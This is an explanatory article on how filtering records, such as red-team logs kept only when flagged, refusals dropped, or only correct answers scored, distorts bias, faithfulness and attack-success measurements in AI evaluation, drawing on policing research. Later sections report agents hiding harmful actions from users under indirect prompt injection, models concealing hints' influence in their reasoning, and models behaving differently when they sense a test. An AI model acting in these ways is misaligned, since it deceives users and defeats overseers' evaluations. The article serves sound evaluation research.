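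Determining the direction of the bias requires further assumptions. The example understates discrimination because jaywalkers meet less force than assault suspects. If officers had used force on 90% of the minority jaywalkers, the records would have shown force in 70% of minority stops against 40% of white stops, greatly overstating the difference among assault suspects. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo therefore assume that the extra stops of minority civilians are no more severe than the rest. They also assume that officers never stop someone only for being white, that force doesn't occur without a stop, and that the civilian's race is as good as random given the recorded circumstances. Under these assumptions, *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* derives bounds on the effect of race and finds that the usual method can severely understate discrimination or hide it entirely.

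Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, replied that a biased first stage does not necessarily invalidate the study of a second one. In their main example, an officer arrests someone, and a prosecutor then reads the case file and decides whether to press charges. If the question is whether the prosecutor discriminates, the exposure is the race that the prosecutor perceives. This perception happens after the arrest, so the arrest is a filter that comes before the exposure, however biased the officer was.

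Their argument needs a condition they call *subset ignorability*. Among arrested people with similar recorded details, the race the prosecutor perceives must be unrelated to how the prosecutor would decide if the file described the person as Black, and also to how they would decide if it described the person as white. There must also be comparable cases of both races, which statisticians call overlap. The analyst can then compare the two races' charging rates within each set of similar cases and average the differences.

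Gaebler and colleagues tested this by simulation, with officers who discriminated both in their arrests and in their reports. The estimates centred on the true value, no matter how biased the arrests were, when the analyst had everything the simulated prosecutor saw. If the analyst lacked the officer's report, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 1% to 30% of the time.

They then studied 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county. Prosecutors charged 51% of Black arrestees and 50% of white ones, and after adjustment the difference was −0.8 percentage points, with an interval from −1.8 to 0.2. The result is less certain than the interval suggests, because some of what the prosecutors saw, such as forensic evidence, was not in the data. In the most extreme case the team considered, an unrecorded factor could have pushed the estimate above 13 points.

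#### The replies

In *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* (2020), Knox, Lowe and Mummolo examined what subset ignorability requires when the same officer decides whether to stop a civilian and whether to use force, even in an ideal experiment that randomly assigns civilians to encounters. Stops of minority civilians include encounters in which officers would stop anyone and encounters in which they would stop only a minority civilian. Stops of white civilians include the first kind and encounters in which officers would stop only a white civilian. Subset ignorability holds only if these two mixtures have exactly the same average potential for force.

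If officers never stop people just for being white, the condition requires them to be as violent towards jaywalkers as towards assault suspects. In another case from the reply, assaults make up two sevenths of potential stops, jaywalking four sevenths and white-only stops one seventh. The difference in force between assaults and white-only stops would then have to be exactly double the difference between assaults and jaywalking, and nothing about policing would make this so. In the system-prompt example, the same condition would require 35.7% of the 180 extra replies to be harmful, but none were.

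The condition is even harder to meet without the ideal experiment, because encounters with white and minority people may then differ from the start in ways the records omit. Knox and colleagues show that the error from those differences would have to exactly cancel the error from selection.

This is a strong objection to using subset ignorability for police force, but it doesn't apply to the prosecutor example, where the balance is not a coincidence. If the prosecutor knows only what is in the file, and the analyst has the whole file, whatever drove the arrest can affect the charging decision only through information the analyst has. In a revised version of the reply, from September 2020, Knox and colleagues allow for this kind of exception. They list the structures in which subset ignorability holds automatically: those with no discrimination in stops, or with no unrecorded common cause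 of the stop and the force. They consider both conditions implausible when the same officer decides on the stop and the force.

Each side also conceded something. Gaebler's team had accused Knox, Lowe and Mummolo of a mathematical error for calling their assumptions necessary. Knox and colleagues answered that the word was imprecise if read out of context and that they regretted the confusion. In the version they published in 2022, Gaebler and colleagues still allow that one person can sometimes count as two deciders. For example, an officer might stop a driver after glimpsing their skin tone, then form a different impression from the name on the licence. But they also say that measuring discrimination by a single decider is "challenging" in the case of officers' use of force.

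*Is this estimand really an average treatment effect?*, a post on the website of Cambridge's Statistical Laboratory, similarly concludes that the claim of necessity is mathematically incorrect. It adds that this makes little practical difference in policing, because it is hard to imagine subset ignorability holding there when the stronger assumptions fail.

#### What "the effect among those stopped" means

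The dispute was partly about which effect to estimate. Rohde and Hazlett separate two that people easily confuse. The *direct effect* among stopped civilians is how the officer's use of force would have changed if the stop had still happened but the civilian's perceived race had been different from then on. The *total effect* among the same civilians is how it would have changed if perceived race had been different from the beginning of the encounter, so it includes the possibility that no stop would have happened. Gaebler's team estimates a direct effect. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo mostly study total effects, and think the direct effect makes little sense in policing because it requires imagining stops that officers would never have made.

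*A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing* (Zhao, Keele and colleagues, 2021) shows that even the total effect among stopped civilians can have the opposite sign from the effect over all encounters. As an extreme case, suppose that 900 of 1,000 encounters involve white civilians and 100 involve minority civilians. In 30% of encounters, officers would stop the civilian only if the civilian were a minority, in 20% only if the civilian were white, and in the rest not at all. They use force on 51% of the minority civilians they stop and 50% of the white ones.

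The effect of belonging to a minority on the risk of force depends on which encounters are averaged. Over all 1,000 encounters, it raises the risk by 5.3 points. But the records contain 180 stops of white civilians, who would not have been stopped if they had belonged to a minority, and only 30 stops of minority civilians, who would not have been stopped if they had been white. Across those 210 records, belonging to a minority lowers the risk by about 36 points on average.

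Zhao and colleagues prefer to estimate a ratio, the risk of force per encounter for minority civilians divided by the risk for white civilians. They start with the ratio among recorded stops and multiply it by a correction:

risk ratio = ratio among stops × (odds that a stop involves a minority civilian / odds that an encounter does)

If 80% of stops but only 25% of encounters involve minority civilians, the correction factor is (0.8/0.2) / (0.25/0.75) = 12. In data from New York's stop-and-frisk programme, the ratio for Black and white civilians was 1.29 among stops. After correction, it rose to between 13.6 and 32.3, depending on which survey supplied the racial make-up of encounters.

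Those figures are rough. Neither survey counted police sightings of civilians, so the team had to substitute the make-up of the population or of people who reported contact with the police. The main estimates also didn't adjust for where the encounters took place. The correction is large enough that the ratio among stops is probably much too low, but the exact multiple depends heavily on which substitute is used.

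A red team usually knows the missing number, because it knows how many attacks it sent. In the system-prompt example, the ratio of harm rates in the archives is 15.6/35.7 = 0.44. Equal numbers of attacks led to 320 archived replies under the new prompt and 140 under the old one, so the correction is 320/140 = 2.29. Multiplying the archive ratio by this correction gives the correct ratio, 1.

The correction works here partly by luck. Police rarely use force on someone they haven't stopped, so discarded encounters add almost nothing to the total uses of force. Discarded replies can be harmful, though, and 50 of them were harmful under each prompt. The corrected ratio compares only the harmful replies that the filter kept. It equals the ratio of all harmful replies only because the filter kept half of them under both prompts.

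#### The premises in a red-team log

Most of the other premises also have a counterpart in AI evaluation:

| What must be true | Needed by | In policing | In a red-team log |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exposure affects retention | Knox and colleagues, for bias | Officers stop minority civilians more readily | One model's replies trip the filter more readily |
| Something unrecorded affects retention and outcome | Knox and colleagues, for bias | Suspicion leads to stops and to force | A skilled attacker draws replies that are more often flagged and more often harmful |
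| The extra records are no more severe | Knox and colleagues, for its direction | Officers use no more force on jaywalkers than on assault suspects | The extra flagged replies are mostly false alarms |
| Discarded records contain no outcomes | Knox and colleagues; Zhao and colleagues | No force without a stop | No harmful reply escapes the filter |
| The exposure comes after the filter | Gaebler and colleagues, in the two-decider case | The prosecutor learns the person's race after the arrest | A reviewer learns the model's name after the filter has run |
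| The records hold everything relevant to the second decision | Gaebler and colleagues | The analyst has the prosecutor's whole file | The analyst has the whole transcript the reviewer read |
| Comparable cases exist in both groups | Gaebler and colleagues | Similar arrests of Black and white people | Similar flagged transcripts from both models |

When the exposure is the model or its system prompt, the reply determines both whether the filter flags it and whether it is harmful, so flagging and harm almost certainly share an unrecorded cause. An evaluator who knows how many attempts were made on each model can check whether the choice of model affects flagging by comparing the share of attempts flagged. Equal shares don't prove that the filter is neutral, because it might flag different kinds of reply from each model at the same overall rate.

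The prosecutor's position is closer to that of a human reviewer. Suppose a company wants to know whether its reviewers grade a flagged transcript more harshly when they think it came from a competitor. The filter has already run by the time they see the model's name, so its biases don't matter for this question. The company can also assign the names to transcripts at random, so it doesn't have to rely on subset ignorability. Comparing the grades would show whether the names influence reviewers, but not which model is safer.

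Some experiments that are difficult or impossible in policing research are easy to run on a chatbot. Rohde and Hazlett remark that measuring the total effect among stopped civilians would require time travel, wiping an officer's memory or seeing two worlds at once. A tester can open a new session and send the same attack to another model. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo object to imagining stops that would never happen, but an evaluator can turn the filter off and archive everything. The evaluator has to do this while the evaluation is running, or at least while the same models and attacks are still available.

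### Scoring every attempt

Researchers often make this mistake, even in experiments, where the timing of the treatment is clear. Montgomery and colleagues examined all 75 experimental articles that three leading political science journals published from 2012 to 2014. Of these, 35 (46.7%) conditioned on a variable that the treatment might have affected: 16 controlled for such a variable, 11 dropped cases because of one, and 8 did both. Nine articles conditioned on a variable that their own analysis showed the treatment had changed. Researchers often had respectable reasons, such as removing participants who had failed an attention check. An evaluator who drops runs in which the agent "didn't engage with the task" is doing much the same thing.

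*Avoiding Post-Treatment Bias in Audit Experiments* (Coppock, 2018) found the error in 7 of 20 audit experiments on legislators and 9 of 29 on employers. In an audit experiment, researchers send similar requests under different names and compare the responses. One team emailed US election officials to ask about voter identification laws. The officials answered 70.5% of emails from senders with non-Latino white names and 64.8% of those from senders with Latino names. The team also wanted to know whether replies to Latino names were less friendly, but officials who didn't reply left no text to rate for friendliness.

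Coppock's simplest remedy is to redefine the outcome so that every email has one. An email counts as 1 if it received a friendly reply and as 0 otherwise, including when it received no reply. Coppock compared this with three other ways of analysing the same data:

| Comparison | Difference for Latino names, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Friendliness among replies | −3.5 | −7.5 to 0.5 |
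| Friendly reply, counted over all emails | −6.1 | −9.5 to −2.7 |
| Matched pairs in which both officials replied | −5.6 | −10.4 to −0.7 |
| Bounds for officials who would reply to either name | −65.8 to 64.5 | −73 to 72.6 |

The bounds require the fewest assumptions but are nearly useless here. The matched pairs give a usable answer only if both officials in each pair would still have replied had the names been swapped, which nobody can verify. Redefining the outcome avoids this assumption because it keeps every email and so preserves the random assignment.

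The −6.1-point difference measures how much less likely a sender with a Latino name was to receive a friendly reply. It does not show that the officials who replied were ruder, because officials sent these senders fewer replies, and that alone would lower the number of friendly ones.

As with Model X and Model Y earlier, we can divide each system prompt's archived harmful replies by all 1,000 attacks, which gives a rate of 5% for both. But if the new prompt had led the filter to catch 30 harmful replies instead of 50, its rate would have fallen to 3% even though the model produced just as many harmful replies.

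The remedy is more useful when the discarded attempts have an obvious value. Red teams sometimes report the average severity of successful attacks, which has the same problem as friendliness among replies. Suppose 200 of 1,000 attacks succeed against an old model, with an average severity of 4 out of 10. A new model blocks most of the easy ones, so only 50 succeed, with an average severity of 7. The new model looks worse if only successful attacks are counted. If failed attacks count as severity 0, the average over all attempts falls from 0.8 to 0.35. The evaluator can still report that successful attacks are more severe on average, but this does not mean that the new model made any particular attack worse.

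To score every attempt, the evaluator must know how many were made under each exposure. If a red-teamer tries forty wordings and submits only one, the evaluator does not have that count.

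## Scores computed only on answered or correct items

A red team can give a failed attack a severity of zero and average over every attempt. In other evaluations, the excluded records have no obvious score. If a chatbot declines to guess which of two people is a thief, its reply shows no prejudice in either direction. If it gets a sum wrong, researchers may disagree about whether its working should count in a test of honest reasoning. Evaluators therefore often score only the questions a model answered, or only those it answered correctly. Two models' scores can then cover different sets of questions.

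### Bias scores and the answer rate

BBQ, a benchmark of social bias that Parrish and colleagues published in 2022, consists of multiple-choice questions about people from different groups. In its ambiguous questions, the text doesn't give enough information to choose between the people described. For example, the text might describe an old man and a young man leaving a phone shop, followed by the question "Who couldn't work his phone?" The options are the old man, the young man and "unknown", which is the correct answer.

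One common score leaves out the "unknown" answers:

conditional score = 2 × (stereotyped answers / all answers that name someone) − 1

It runs from −1 to 1, and a model whose answers are evenly split scores 0. For ambiguous questions, BBQ multiplies it by the error rate:

ambiguous score = (1 − accuracy) × conditional score

Since "unknown" is the only correct answer, 1 − accuracy is the share of questions on which the model names someone. The ambiguous score is therefore that share times a measure of how lopsided the answers are.

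Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, used the same factorisation to find out what training had changed. Let A be the answer rate, L the stereotyped share of the answers, and S = A × L the share of all ambiguous questions that get a stereotyped answer. If 0 marks the model before training and 1 the model after it, then

change in S = L₀ × (change in A) + A₁ × (change in L)

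This is algebra and holds for any two models. Qwen3.8-27B named someone on 18.6% of the 8,139 ambiguous questions that Han took from KoBBQ, the Korean version of BBQ. Of those answers, 86.2% were stereotyped, so S, the share of all the questions that got a stereotyped answer, was 16.0%.

Han wanted to change only how the model writes Korean, by making its replies shorter and removing most of the lists and headings. The training objective didn't mention bias or abstention. To see whether any effect came from the new style or just from further training, Han trained several versions by the same recipe on different target texts, with three runs of each:

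| Target text | Change in answer rate, in percentage points | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Short, rewritten in the new style | +1.34, +0.46, +0.65 | +0.82 |
| Original long responses | −1.39, −1.60, −1.60 | −1.53 |
| Original responses, cut short | −0.58, −0.01, −0.87 | −0.49 |
| Short, but keeping hedges and questions | −0.64, +1.71, −2.52 | −0.48 |

The first two rows differ by 2.3 points, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 3.6, so something about the form of the target text changed how willing the model was to guess about people. Han couldn't establish which feature was responsible, because the fourth version varied too much between runs. Two of the three style runs, taken individually, also can't be distinguished from the original model.

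Han made 17 such comparisons between trained versions and the original model. The answer-rate term ranged from −13.4 to +1.5 points, while the term for the stereotyped share stayed between 0 and 0.45. L describes a different set of questions before and after training, so Han rejects the conclusion that training changed how often the model answered without changing its prejudices.

#### Why a rising share need not mean a changed preference

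The problem is easiest to see in a later stage of the project. Han took a style-trained version and trained it further on 2,757 pairs of preferred and rejected responses to socially loaded scenarios. The stereotyped share of its answers rose from 86.2% to 93.0%, which raises the conditional score from 0.72 to 0.86. By that score, safety training made the model more prejudiced. But stereotyped answers fell from 17.2% to 6.7% of all readable replies. Han tracked each question through the change:

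| Before safety training | "Unknown" after | Stereotyped after | Counter-stereotyped after | Unreadable after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" (6,519) | 6,421 | 11 | 0 | 87 |
| Stereotyped (1,397) | 827 | 517 | 10 | 43 |
| Counter-stereotyped (223) | 168 | 7 | 30 | 18 |

The model switched to a stereotyped answer on only 18 questions. The share rose mainly because the training turned 75% of the counter-stereotyped answers into "unknown" but only 59% of the stereotyped ones. The same effect appeared in the classifier example, where the harm rate in an archive depended on how many harmless replies the classifier let in.

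In the table, both versions named someone on 564 of the same questions. On those questions, the stereotyped share was 93.4% before safety training and 92.9% after it, so the apparent rise of seven points disappears. These 564 questions are the always-kept group, and they make up only 7% of the total. We can't tell from them whom the later version would have named on the 995 questions where it switched to "unknown", and there may be no such preference.

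Of the questions that at least one of the two versions answered, both answered just 35%. Even for the original model and the style-trained version, neither of which gave any unreadable replies, the overlap was only 86%. Han also ran a rough check that shuffled the labels of the two versions. Shuffling alone produced gaps of between 4.7 and 7.0 points in the stereotyped share, and the real gap fell within that range.

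The line between answered and unanswered is also less stable than it appears in a benchmark table. Han put the same questions to the safety-trained version with the options in each of three orders. On 7.8% of the questions, the order alone determined whether the model named someone. Han had set a minimum abstention rate of 93% in advance, and the model met it under two of ten equally defensible orderings. Retraining with two different random seeds raised the share of unreadable replies from 1.8% to 7.2% and 9.3%. Dropping unreadable replies also biases the results. Han reread the 148 in the main run and found that the model had chosen someone in 42 of them, and in 34 of those it had chosen the stereotyped person.

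Reply length caused a related problem in Han's other measure, which was how often the model volunteers the risk warnings set out in a Korean standard for selling investments. Style training lowered this rate by about 22 percentage points. Adjusting statistically for length reversed the sign of the effect, but the training had itself changed the length, so Han discarded that analysis and instead told each model how long its replies should be. At 400 and 800 characters, the style-trained model gave 3 to 5 points fewer warnings than the original, and at 100 and 200 characters there was no clear difference. Most of the drop can thus be reproduced just by asking for short replies. (The stored records can't confirm which version of the model produced which of these replies, as Han acknowledges.)

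### When auditors drop refusals

BBQ questions include "unknown" as an option, so an abstention can be counted as an answer. In open-ended tests, a model that declines to answer writes something like "I can't assist with that request", and auditors often delete such replies before scoring because they seem to contain nothing to score.

This deletion can hide differences in how a model treats groups of people. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) collected 720 replies from three small open-weight models to prompts about American and North Korean people with mental health conditions. Half the prompts asked how the model would feel about, for example, renting a room to the person. The other half asked what should be done in matters such as housing assistance. All 154 confirmed refusals came from one model, Llama 3.1 8B. When asked how it would feel, it refused 43 of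 60 North Korean prompts and 20 of 60 American ones, a ratio of 2.15. When asked what should be done, it refused 58 of 60 and 33 of 60, a ratio of 1.76.

Kashif and colleagues tested seven scoring instruments, including word lists, a toxicity classifier and language models acting as judges. For most of them, putting the refusals back had no effect or made the distortion worse. On the first set of prompts, a word list called Bias-Lexicon had rated replies about North Koreans 2.16 times as biased as replies about Americans, and including refusals lowered the ratio to 1.95. For a judge based on the Mistral model, the ratio fell from 4.96 to 3.78. Both instruments treat a polite refusal as unbiased text, so including refusals made the model's treatment of the group it refused more often look better.

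One word list, HurtLex, seemed to detect the problem only because of a single entry, "can". Kashif and colleagues found that the software splits "can't" into "can" and "t", so every refusal counted as hurtful and the list's ratio rose from 0.79 to 1.18. Without that entry, the ratio was 0.77.

Scoring every attempt, which worked for the emails to election officials, therefore works only if the value given to missing records fits the question. A refusal contains no biased language, so scoring it as clean is right for a question about language but badly wrong for one about equal service. A better judge wouldn't help much, because a judge that reads one reply at a time can't detect which group the model refuses more often. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting both the refusal rate for each group and the bias among completed replies. The second figure is still a conditional score, with all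 the limits of Han's L. For North Korean prompts in the first half of the test, it is computed from only 17 of Llama's 60 replies.

The first figure depends on recognising refusals, which are easy to miss. Twenty of Llama's refusals used a curly apostrophe in "can't", which the original search pattern missed. If nobody had noticed, the ratio in the second half would have been 1.15 instead of 1.76. The study's evidence comes from only one model that refused, and some of its refusals may reflect caution about sanctions on North Korea rather than about North Koreans. The study shows that deleting refusals can hide a large disparity, but not how often this happens.

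#### Suppressing the refusal

Another approach is to make the model answer. *Silenced Biases* (Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues, 2025) altered the internal activity of ten models to make them less likely to refuse, then asked them bluntly which group best fits a description. When asked which nationality was most likely to make a strong job candidate, the altered Llama 3.1 8B chose "American" 810% more often than it would have if its answers had been evenly split.

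Such results could come from the alteration rather than the original model. Himelstein and colleagues tested for this by running BBQ on both versions of Llama. When "unknown" was an available answer, the alteration lowered the refusal rate on ambiguous questions only from 73% to 69%, and the bias scores barely changed. When they removed that option, the original model still refused 69% of the time but the altered one refused only 37%, and more extreme biases appeared. The first comparison is reassuring about the method, but it can't show whether the answers that emerged only in the second reflect the original model, which gave no answers to those questions.

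Users of the ordinary chatbot also never see the suppressed answers that the altered model gives, so an evaluator should use S and the refusal rates to measure what users encounter. The suppressed answers are more useful for predicting what would happen if the safeguards failed. A high refusal rate is poor evidence that the underlying preferences are fair. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) gave models a neutral option in several bias tests and found hardly any rank correlation between how often a model chose it and how skewed its other choices were. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) finds that, for small models trained to imitate larger ones, common bias metrics show an improvement whenever the refusal rate changes.

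Reporting the share of items left out alongside the score at least lets readers see the trade-off between coverage and reliability. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a test of models that grade text and images, lets the model reply "N/A" and excludes those items from the score, but publishes the share excluded. In one of its tests, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-VL declined to grade nearly half the items. They were as unreliable as before on the items they did grade, which a single combined figure might have hidden.

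### Faithfulness scores on correct answers

Correctness is another common filter. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. Researchers call the reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached the answer. One test is to change a step in the reasoning and see whether the answer changes as it should. Some researchers run this test only on items the model originally answered correctly, partly because reasoning that led to a wrong answer is hard to interpret.

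Pan and Pan measured the effect of this restriction. To score the response to a change even when the original answer was wrong, they generated arithmetic problems in which each step uses the results of earlier steps. For every problem, they made a second version that fixed one intermediate value, for example by stating that step 3 equals 12. A program computed the correct answer to both versions, and the model received each version as a separate task. Pan and Pan counted the model as correct on a problem if it solved the original, and as compliant if its answer to the edited version matched the program's.

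GLM-5.3, a model from ZhipuAI, attempted 1,000 problems. It solved 515 of the originals and complied with the edit on 299 of those, or 58.1%. It also complied on 208 of the 485 that it had got wrong. Over all 1,000 problems, its compliance rate was therefore 50.7%, and keeping only the correct answers raised it by 7.4 points. Pan and Pan ran three other models that also made mistakes:

| Model | Problems | Accuracy | Compliance, all | Compliance, correct only | Gap in points (95% interval) |
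|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 1,000 | 51.5% | 50.7% | 58.1% | 7.4 (4.3 to 10.4) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 300 | 48.3% | 52.7% | 58.6% | 6.0 (0.2 to 11.8) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 200 | 66.5% | 55.5% | 57.9% | 2.4 (−2.6 to 7.2) |
| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 79.0% | 44.0% | 45.6% | 1.6 (−3.4 to 6.6) |

The intervals for the last two models include zero, so those runs alone don't show that the filter mattered. Pooling all four models gives clearer evidence. The odds of compliance were 1.7 times as high on problems the model had solved as on those it hadn't, and the association remains detectable without GLM-5.3. Two other models solved every problem, so the filter removed nothing and their gap was necessarily zero.

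DeepSeek-V4-Pro has the highest compliance rate of the four models over all problems but drops to third when only correct answers count. The top three are within a point of one another on the filtered score, so the drop doesn't prove that the filter misranks them. But a gap of this size could easily reorder models with similar scores.

Even here, the smaller choice of how to count missing answers affected the result. GLM-5.3 gave no readable answer to 72 of the edited problems, and Pan and Pan counted these as failures to comply. Leaving them out lowers the gap only slightly, to 7.1 points. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, leaving out such cases lowers the gap from 6.0 to 5.2 points.

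#### Looking for the cause

Difficulty is the most natural explanation. If a model does worse on both the original and the edited version of a hard problem, keeping only correct answers selects easy problems, on which compliance is higher. The problems can be grouped by the number of operations that Pan and Pan could have edited. On problems with one such operation, GLM-5.3 solved 75% of the originals and complied with 92% of the edits. On problems with eight, it solved 36% and complied with 42%.

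The covariance behind the gap splits exactly into a part between these groups and a part within them. For GLM-5.3, the part between groups is 3.1 of the 7.4 points, or 42.8% of the gap. This share is an association and depends on the grouping. It was 26.6% when Pan and Pan grouped the same records by how far the edit moved the correct answer. The number of operations is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, since compliance was 38% on problems with three operations and 55% on those with eleven. More than half of the gap is unexplained in these data.

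Pan and Pan considered a second explanation. The problems contained a planted value that usually equalled the correct answer. A model could get the original problem right either by working through it or by copying this value, which makes a correct answer a collider. The edit changed the correct answer but not the planted value, so a model that copied would get the original right and the edited version wrong.

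They found no sign of this in the main runs. Their detector flagged no copying, and a formula based on copying predicted gaps of 11.7 to 56.3 points, many times larger than the actual gaps. However, the detector can't detect a model silently copying a planted value that happens to be right, and 72% of the values were right. They also compared DeepSeek-V4-Flash's compliance on problems with right and wrong planted values and found no meaningful difference (53.8% and 55.4%). These results don't support the copying explanation, but they don't rule it out.

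Models can be made to copy a stated value. In a small separate test, Pan and Pan told several models to rely on a value described as "definitive". DeepSeek-V4-Pro followed a wrong value in all 12 attempts, while GLM-5.2 never did in five. All 12 DeepSeek answers were wrong, so an evaluator who kept only correct answers would have discarded them. In at least one case, the model worked out the right value and then replaced it in its final answer, which is the kind of mismatch between reasoning and answer that a faithfulness test is supposed to find.

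If copying were common, the filter could reverse a ranking. In one of Pan and Pan's simulations, a model with a true compliance rate of 45% scores 50% on correct answers, while a model with a true rate of 70% scores 31%. The reversal requires honest reasoning to fail almost always without the shortcut. When they let it succeed 10% of the time without the shortcut and kept the other settings the same, only 3 of 39,999 simulated combinations reversed the ranking.

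It is also not entirely clear what the unfiltered 50.7% measures. Complying with the edit meant solving a slightly different sum, which takes arithmetic skill as well as faithful reasoning. This may partly explain why compliance and correctness go together. Pan and Pan call compliance on wrongly solved problems ambiguous, since the answer may have matched by coincidence. These doubts don't change the calculated gap. The size of the gap for reasoning in ordinary language is unknown, because an edited argument rarely has one correct conclusion that a program can compute.

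### When the filter is part of the question

Pan and Pan also examined 18 papers on faithfulness and related tests and found that researchers select cases in several ways. Arcuschin and colleagues looked for shortcuts only in correct answers to competition mathematics problems, but used every retained pair of questions in another analysis. Tutek and colleagues kept questions on which a model gave the same answer with and without written reasoning, whether or not it was right. Pan and Pan didn't sample the papers systematically, so their review can't show how common each practice is.

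Chen and colleagues used a different kind of rule in 2025, one that defines the quantity being measured. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a certain option is correct. They kept only the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer to the hinted option, then checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint. When a hint had no effect, there was no influence to acknowledge, so including those cases would have measured something else.

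A score like this has a clear meaning for one model. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Each figure covers only the hints that worked on that model, so it is not the share of all hinted questions on which the model hid something, which also depends on how often hints work.

Comparing two models is harder because different hints work on different models. Suppose models P and Q each acknowledge 90% of the crude hints that sway them and 40% of the subtle ones. Testers give each model 500 crude hints and 500 subtle ones. P changes its answer for 100 of each kind, while Q changes its answer for 20 crude hints and 100 subtle ones.

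| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Swayed by crude hints | 100 | 20 |
| Swayed by subtle hints | 100 | 100 |
| Hints acknowledged | 130 | 58 |
| Acknowledged, as a share of cases swayed | 65% | 48% |
| Swayed without acknowledgment, as a share of all hints | 7.0% | 6.2% |

Model Q looks much less candid only because it resisted most of the crude hints, which both models readily acknowledge. It concealed a hint's influence on a slightly smaller share of all hinted questions. If the evaluator gives crude and subtle hints equal weight, both models score 65%. That comparison is fair if the swayed cases within each hint type are alike, but they may not be, because a model that is strong in a subject will probably change its answer only on the questions that are hardest for it. The evaluator could instead compare the models on questions where the same hint swayed both, but that sample would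 be smaller and less typical.

The differences in real data are large enough for this to matter. Young put 498 questions to 12 open-weight models, once without a hint and once with each of six types of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 of them. Overall acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Rates also varied strongly by hint type, and the two lowest were 35.5% and 53.9%. Two models with similar overall rates could therefore differ mainly in which hints change their answers. A different mix of hints is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 39.7% and 89.9%, but to compare models a few points apart, readers need the rate for each hint type and the number of cases behind it.

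Scores also depend on how the kept cases are classified. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart. Written reasoning may still be relevant to the answer when it doesn't mention the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) gives examples in which a hint changed the reasoning without appearing in it. In one, the model reinterpreted an "electrical path" as a physical path that must stay clear, which helped to justify the hinted answer. A low score shows that a model rarely names the hint, but a reader may still be able to learn something from its reasoning.

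### Transcripts in which the model mentions the test

Some evaluators consider dropping transcripts in which a model writes that it is probably being tested, because its behaviour there may not resemble its behaviour with real users. The remark is a post-exposure variable. Models differ in how often they make it, and some prompts invite it more than others, so dropping these transcripts leaves each model with a different mix of prompts. Dropping them removes the distorted behaviour only to the extent that the behaviour and the remark occur together, and the evidence on that is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Schoen and colleagues in which adding or removing such remarks changed how often models acted covertly, and work by Aranguri and Bloom in which models that made them often behaved more safely. It also cites Knecht and colleagues,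 who found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) separates recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it. Recognising a test and mentioning it do not always occur together. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared an internal signal that distinguishes tests from ordinary use with what six models wrote, and the rank correlation was always below 0.19. Models can also act on a test without mentioning it. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add type hints (notes on what kind of data a piece of code expects) more often when a task looked like a test. They then resampled one model's reasoning until their detector found no mention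 of testing, and the model still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in apparent tests than in apparent deployment. In a smaller model the difference was 65 points. Dropping the transcripts that mention a test can therefore leave much of the test-specific behaviour in the score, so an evaluator who drops them should also report the result with them included and the number dropped for each model.

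## Red-team logs that keep only successful, submitted or published cases

Red teams usually summarise their results as an attack success rate, but the denominator varies. It can be the number of attempts, different prompts, goals (the harmful results the attackers wanted), participants, or attacks submitted for judging. A log that keeps only the successes may contain none of these numbers.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes enough counts from one competition to calculate the attack success rate in several ways. Over three weeks, 464 participants attacked agents built on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and hid it from the user. Participants saw the agent's reply to each attempt before choosing which attempts to send to the judges.

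| Denominator | What the rate measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | How often an attempt led to a confirmed success | 8,648 of 271,588 (3.2%) |
| Submissions | How often the judges accepted an attack that a participant had submitted | 8,648 of 67,634 (12.8%) |
| Goals | Share of scenarios in which at least one attack on a given model worked | 13 of 37 for Claude Opus 4.5, all 37 for Gemini 2.5 Pro |

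The rate per prompt is the same as the rate per attempt here, because the organisers removed exact repeats of an attack on the same model and scenario. To find the share of participants who succeeded, we would need the number of successes for each person.

No judge looked at the 203,954 attempts that participants didn't submit, and the 3.2% rate is calculated as if they all failed. Most probably did, since participants had seen the replies and wanted to win. But participants may have missed some successes or not bothered to submit them. If 1% of the unsubmitted attempts succeeded, the true rate would be 3.9%.

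Requiring the agent to hide its action adds another filter, and it affects the models differently. About 16% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro led to the harmful action, and 53% of those also passed the concealment test, for a success rate of 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures work out to roughly 2% and 24%, for a success rate of 0.5%. Gemini took the harmful action about eight times as often as Opus, but its success rate was 17 times as high.

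### Stopping at the first success

Researchers who automate their attacks often count a goal as met if any attempt succeeds, and stop once one does. If each attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (p = 1%), the chance of at least one success is about 60% in 90 attempts and 98% in 392. If testers pursue 100 goals, make up to 392 attempts at each, stop at the first success and log only the successful attempts, the log will hold about 98 successes. Readers won't be able to tell from the log that the testers made nearly 10,000 attempts.

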